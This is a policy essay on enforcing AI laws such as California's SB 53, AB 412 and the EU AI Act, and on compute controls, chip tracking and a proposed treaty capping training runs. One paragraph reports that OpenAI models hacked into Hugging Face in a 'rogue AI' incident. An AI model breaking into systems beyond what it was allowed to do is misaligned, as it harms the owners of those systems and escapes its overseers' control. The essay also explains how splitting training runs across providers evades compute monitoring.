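The Midas Project says OpenAI broke SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called its own wording on GPT-5.3-Codex "ambiguous" and admitted it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy. A company benefits when it can write an unclear rule and then interpret it in its own favour. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

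The later allegation is easier to check, because anyone can look for the tiers in the published safety reports. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found none. One of the four categories is loss of control, which the other framework that OpenAI used does not assess. California is not publicly known to have fined anyone under SB 53. A campaigning group made the allegations and no court has tested them, but the missing tiers look like a stronger case than the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

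The most serious known incident exposed a gap in the law's coverage that better enforcement would not have closed. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The Act treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and a computer break-in usually causes neither. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked for a stronger version, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

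Companies can also stay compliant by changing their promises. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public safety frameworks of 12 developers and traced 710 commitments through successive versions. Of the changes, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts of the revisions, developers did not clearly identify 64% of material changes, or 30% under a more lenient standard. They left weakened commitments unmentioned more often than strengthened ones (70% against 52%).

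These figures need some caution. A language model did the first round of coding, only Zhu checked it by hand, and a change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment counted as weakening it. The corpus also includes versions from before SB 53 took effect. Still, the law has a clear gap, because it requires a company to publish a changed framework with a justification within 30 days but not to list what changed.

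Most large Western developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) names Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral among the first 26 signatories, and reports that Meta declined. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No large Chinese developer was on the first list. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must meet them another way, so a signature is a weak measure of compliance.

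The Commission has tried to make its threats believable. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). National governments have been slower. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point for the Act, according to a Chinese business news report (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

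On this record, hobbyists have done little to damage the credibility of AI laws, and companies that the authorities can easily find have done more by interpreting or rewriting their own rules without any visible penalty.

### A duty that small developers may be unable to meet

AB 412, a California bill from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require generative AI developers to identify and disclose the copyrighted works they trained on. When lawmakers took up the bill again in June 2026, Mullin (2026) called compliance "practically impossible" in *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

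The numbers support him for models trained on web pages. Under the 20-token rule, even a small chatbot with 560 million parameters trains on about 11 billion tokens, or 11 million pages at 1,000 tokens a page. A person who spent one minute on each page would need 21 years without sleep. Software could do the matching much faster, but it would need a complete register of works, and none exists. A page may also quote a song or a photograph's caption owned by someone with no connection to the site.

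A large company could at least hire lawyers and license more of its data. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a downloaded model has a worse problem, because the original developer may never have published the training data.

The bill does address a real grievance, because copyright owners usually cannot tell whether a developer used their work. The objection is also weaker for developers who licensed their data or chose it one collection at a time, since they can say where it came from.

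California already has a milder rule, AB 2013. Since January 2026, it has required developers to publish a general summary of the data behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians, free or paid. The law has no compute threshold, and fine-tuning a model can require a new summary. It may therefore cover a hobbyist who posts a modified chatbot, though that person could write the summary in an evening.

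If AB 412 required a full list of works, nearly every developer who trained on web pages would break it. Whoever enforced it would gain most from pursuing companies with money, while hobbyists would rely on going unnoticed. Start-ups would be worst off, because they would have enough money to be worth suing but too little to comply. A duty to list datasets, and to answer copyright owners' questions as far as the developer's records allow, would give owners less information, but small developers could obey it.

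## Measures that would widen enforcement, and their costs

Authorities learn about AI training mostly from what developers publish and from incidents too public to hide. Governments could collect more information or put controls on the hardware. The table lists the main options in the US and the EU, from least to most intrusive.

| Measure | Enacted by December 2026 | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
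| Whistleblower protection and rewards | Protection in California and the EU | Federal protection in the US; rewards |
| Public register of large developers | EU list of systemic-risk models; ownership filings in New York and Illinois | Federal registry under the FRONTIER Act |
| Identity checks by cloud providers | Indirectly, through the US remote-access rule | A general duty to identify large customers |
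| Registers of chips and clusters | None | Location checks on exported chips; an international register of clusters |
| Controls built into chips | None | Meters and remote shut-off |
| Limits on consumer graphics cards | US export limits on the fastest cards | A cap on unmonitored computing power |

### Whistleblowers and registers

Employees often know about a breach long before a regulator does, and protecting them from dismissal costs the state little. SB 53 protects only staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other engineers who discovered a hidden training run would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect AI workers across the United States.

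A reward matters more to someone who expects never to work in the industry again. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, and has paid them over $2 billion in total. At the same rates, an informant would receive at most $300,000 from SB 53's maximum fine, less than many AI researchers earn in a year. Under the FRONTIER Act's daily fines, an informant would receive $3 million to $9 million if a developer withheld a required report for a month.

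Informants are also one of the few ways to learn what a foreign developer does in private. California can't stop a company in Singapore from firing an employee who reports it, but it could pay that employee a reward, as the SEC has done for informants who live abroad. A hobbyist working alone has no colleagues who might report them. Paying neighbours and online acquaintances to do so would encourage false accusations, which might lead police to search innocent people's computers.

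A public register shows which developers accept that the law covers them. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would require an Under Secretary of Commerce to maintain a public register of the large developers that have filed. This register would affect privacy little, since it would list companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI. A register can't reveal a developer that stays off it, but a cloud provider or investor could notice that a company training on a huge scale was missing. It would therefore put some pressure on foreign firms that need American suppliers, but none on hobbyists.

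### Identity checks in the cloud

"Know your customer" rules, borrowed from banking, would make cloud companies find out who is renting large amounts of computing power, who owns the customer and what the work is for. Executive Order 14110 called for such checks on foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The remote-access rule has brought part of the idea back, because data centres that want American chips now need to know where their large customers are headquartered.

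Providers already record chip-hours for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review of 20 possible controls, describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold. Providers would not need to see the customer's data or code. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 31 million B200 chip-hours. A warning at a tenth of that would come after the customer had spent about $19 million, so nobody renting a server to fine-tune a model would trigger it.

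A developer could avoid the warning by splitting a run among several providers. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring" and note that methods for training over the internet make it easier. The machines in INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, which leaves little traffic to connect one provider's customer with another's. Detecting this would require competing providers to share information about their customers. The checks also miss developers that own their chips, including Google and hobbyists with gaming PCs.

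Software can try to identify training from a machine's power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten types of model when customers made no attempt to disguise their work. Even at that accuracy, most flagged jobs would be false positives if training runs were rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs and the software misjudged 5% of each kind, it would correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs. About five in six investigations would then concern someone who had not trained a model.

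### Tracking chips

The Chip Security Act would make exporters verify where advanced chips are after they leave the United States. The Office of Sen. Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) listed it in July as one of three measures likely to join the annual defence bill. The Senate Banking chair, Tim Scott, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The negotiated defence bill includes a requirement to track exported chips, but Congress had not passed the bill as of early December.

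Regulators could choose among inspections, statements from the owner, and location checks over the internet. In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so:

maximum distance ≈ 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shanghai. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because ordinary network congestion can delay a message.

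The industry disagrees about whether this would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's claim that NVIDIA, a member of the association, told him privately it could comply. Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment.

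Weak drafting may be a bigger problem than the technology. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but the argument for surprise inspections is sound, and nuclear inspectors already use them.

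Tracking would help against smuggling, but it would not have revealed Chinese companies lawfully renting chips in Malaysia, because those chips were where they were supposed to be. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) covers exports of chips in class 3A090, which has included NVIDIA's fastest gaming cards since 2023. It would not affect gaming PCs in the United States, but a German gamer's card could have to report its location unless the final text or the regulators exempt consumer products.

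### Controls built into chips

A chip could also measure or limit its own work. Ansari describes three designs:

- **Many small locks.** Up to 10,000 security circuits across the chip would each let it work only while it had an unused allowance. At 40,000 transistors each, they would take up 0.5% of an H100.
- **One guard processor.** A second processor in a sealed case would check everything that enters or leaves the main chip. It is easier to protect, but the whole system fails if someone defeats it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
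- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts its operations so that engineers can measure performance. Using those counts would be cheap, but the owner can get at them through the chip's built-in software.

None of these chip controls is ready. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread. If work began now, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, a single gaming card may be able to train the equivalent of today's 10²⁵ FLOP models, and older chips without controls would still be in use.

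A chip that can be switched off remotely is also a security risk, since a hacker or a hostile government might gain control of the switch. Foreign buyers are aware of this risk. China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, and NVIDIA replied within days that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them.

A milder proposal would allow expensive AI chips to run only approved software. Supporters point out that iPhones and game consoles already run only software their makers have approved, and they argue that most people would never notice the restriction on AI chips. But someone who dislikes a console's restrictions can buy a PC instead, and a legal requirement covering all powerful chips would remove that choice.

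### Limits on graphics cards

In 2021, during a shortage of gaming cards, NVIDIA tried to steer more of them to gamers by selling the RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks NVIDIA accidentally released software that removed the limit. By 2022, miners had a program that bypassed it completely. A limit on AI training would be harder to design, because games now use the same kind of arithmetic to sharpen their images.

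Capping memory would be simpler, but hobbyists could still fine-tune small models. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 gigabytes when its weights are stored in four bits each, so it could be fine-tuned on a card limited to 16 gigabytes. The cap would also have to cover more than graphics cards, since computers such as Apple's 2025 Mac Studio, which was available with 512 gigabytes, share memory between the processor and graphics hardware.

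A register of home hardware would mostly record people who play games. Jon Peddie Research counted about 35 million desktop graphics cards sold in 2024. If administration cost $10 per card, registering a year's sales would cost $350 million, not including the cost of investigating training runs. The authorities would also hold a list of people who own powerful computers, nearly all of whom are not suspected of anything.

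### A treaty to stop large training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose much stricter controls in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would stop countries from developing AI capable of destroying humanity until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. They acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign it.

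The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would run the inspections. The treaty would set three compute limits, shown here with the time home machines would need to reach them at 40% utilisation.

| Training compute | Rule above this amount | One RTX 5090 | Eight RTX 5090s | 40 RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
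| 10²² FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring | 3.8 years | 5.7 months | 5 weeks |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of models that predate the treaty | 38 years | 4.7 years | 11 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 380 years | 47 years | 9.5 years |

To train a model with more than 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to show the technical body all of its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would then have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

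The treaty also limits hardware. Any set of chips with more speed or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and submit a register with their locations and, where available, the chips' serial numbers, then update it at least every 90 days. Every planned transfer of AI chips would need 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval.

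Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because the chips cost about $500,000, which puts the limit beyond nearly every hobbyist. Gaming cards reach it more cheaply:

| Measure | Limit | One RTX 5090 | Cards needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in 16-bit arithmetic | 15,824 trillion FLOP per second | 209.5 trillion | 76 |
| Memory | 1,280 gigabytes | 32 gigabytes | 41 |
| Total processing performance, from the card's 4-bit speed | 253,184 | 6,704 | 38 |

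Thirty-eight cards would cost about $76,000 at the launch price and draw nearly 22 kilowatts. An eight-card PC would have about a fifth of the permitted hardware. Ordinary machines come closer to the memory limit. Three linked Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes each would exceed it for under $30,000, if shared memory counts. It might count, because the treaty's definition of an AI chip includes hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI.

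Most hobbyists could therefore continue to run and fine-tune downloaded models, since an evening's run uses about 20,000 times less compute than the lowest limit. The person most affected would be someone who wanted to train a model for six months on an eight-card PC, which would require a home visit by inspectors from two governments. Pooled training would be much harder. A server with eight B200s is equivalent to about 18 H100s, so a typical participant in Covenant-72B would already have been over the limit.

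Small clusters would also be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to locate and clusters of 10,000 probably fairly easy, but that locating those with fewer than 100 could be quite hard. The limit they propose is well below 100 chips. Governments would rely on sales records and informants, and would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor purchases above one H100-equivalent (three to five RTX 5090s). An ordinary enthusiast's purchases could therefore be recorded.

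The treaty's ban on some research could affect hobbyists more than its hardware limits would. It would restrict research into ways to greatly reduce the compute needed for training, methods of training over the internet, and more efficient AI chips. People who compete to train small language models in fewer steps do this kind of research on modest budgets. Where the technical body prohibited such work entirely, governments would also have to stop people from publishing or teaching it. Hobbyists in the United States could argue that the ban violates free speech. Scher and colleagues cite the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons research as a precedent, but note that the courts have never settled whether those rules are constitutional.

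### Whether to control home computers

Scher and colleagues would restrict research because they want to avoid monitoring home computers, which might not be possible and which they consider morally undesirable. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, the cluster limit would have to shrink by two thirds each year to prevent the same capabilities, and it would fall below a single RTX 5090 in three to four years. They set the 10²⁴ FLOP limit with the methods of August 2025 in mind. At that rate of improvement, the same compute would already be enough by December 2026 to train a model that needed about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025.

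Governments could also lower the compute limit as training methods improve. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could do this when it judges it necessary. The reasoning is consistent if one accepts that a single dangerous model anywhere would be a catastrophe. But unless governments also manage to halt research, the same reasoning would justify lowering the limit until it covered ordinary computers.

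Muffett, a defender of personal computing, predicts in *Two thoughts on the Future of AI Regulation, Part 2* that governments will cap how much computing power people may have at home, and will register and tax anyone who exceeds the cap. He recalls that governments once put export controls on game consoles for fear that hostile countries would use them for weapons research. In his view, limits on scale leave abuse to people skilled enough to evade them, and the public never learns to recognise that abuse.

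None of the enacted American or European AI laws contains such a cap, and most legislators have moved the other way by adding revenue and spending floors. Muffett has so far been wrong about what governments would do, but he is right that the reasoning behind compute limits leads toward such a cap, as the treaty's own calculations confirm. A government that wanted to reassure people could write an exemption for consumer hardware into the statute, so that removing it would take a new vote.

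A third group would leave home training alone and prepare for misuse. Kryś and colleagues think intervention may be unnecessary if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and defences become good enough, though they take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. Software makers can use the best models to find and repair flaws before weaker models exploit them. These defences also work against models that people have already downloaded, which no training law can recall.

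Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks will always be cheaper than the defence, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even if defenders would eventually win, attackers may have the advantage for a while. Models that run on home computers are roughly six to twelve months behind the frontier on general benchmarks, so a defence that takes three years to install would arrive too late, and hospitals and water companies often run old software for longer than that.

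Whether wider enforcement is justified probably depends on the threat. For hacking, the delay before hobbyists catch up gives defenders an opportunity, if they get the strongest models first and use them. For biological weapons, checking DNA orders costs far less than monitoring millions of computers and intrudes on far fewer people, but it works only if nearly every supplier takes part. If a model trained at home could cause mass deaths despite such checks, the case for controlling hardware would be much stronger. At present, the controls that would reach hobbyists are expensive and intrusive, and there is little evidence that training a model from scratch at home poses that kind of danger.

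### International agreement as an answer to havens

If every country with enough chips applied the same rules, a developer would gain nothing by training abroad. A few governments may be enough to achieve this, because they could deny chips to a country with looser rules. Scher and colleagues note that NVIDIA designs most AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for them, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to their production. China is the main exception because it has its own chip industry, which is one reason the treaty needs it as a leading member.

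*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The version by Scher and colleagues adds pressure on countries that refuse to join. Members would normally deny them AI chips, could impose sanctions, and might eventually act to disrupt a dangerous project. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries, but under the same monitoring as everyone else. This would deal with havens more directly than any current law does, but it would risk serious conflict with a state that refused to comply.

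Published accounts of the AI talks between the United States and China mention no limit on training and no promise by either country to help enforce the other's AI laws. The two countries announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump mentioned joint guardrails without giving details, and China's account said that humans should always control AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep people involved in military decisions, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included it.

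The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has wider membership but little force. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web reported that signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, without deadlines or common limits on risk. The Call has no reported rule on training abroad. But a company's promise to test its models can apply wherever it trains them, so the Call might help when a signatory moves a training run overseas.

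Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is still an outline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Nothing so far announced covers where training takes place or the collection of another country's fines. Britain plans to pursue the compact through its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States, China, Indonesia and Brazil. Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which all host or plan large data centres for foreign developers, are not G20 members.

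A group of countries can sometimes act against havens without their consent. Under the global minimum tax that more than 130 countries agreed to in 2021, if a large multinational pays less than 15% tax in one country, others can collect the difference. An AI agreement could similarly let members bar any model whose developer had not followed the agreed checks during training, wherever the training took place. The main weakness of such schemes is that a country can secure an exemption for its own companies, as the United States later did for its multinationals. An AI agreement that exempted US companies would leave out most of the leading developers.
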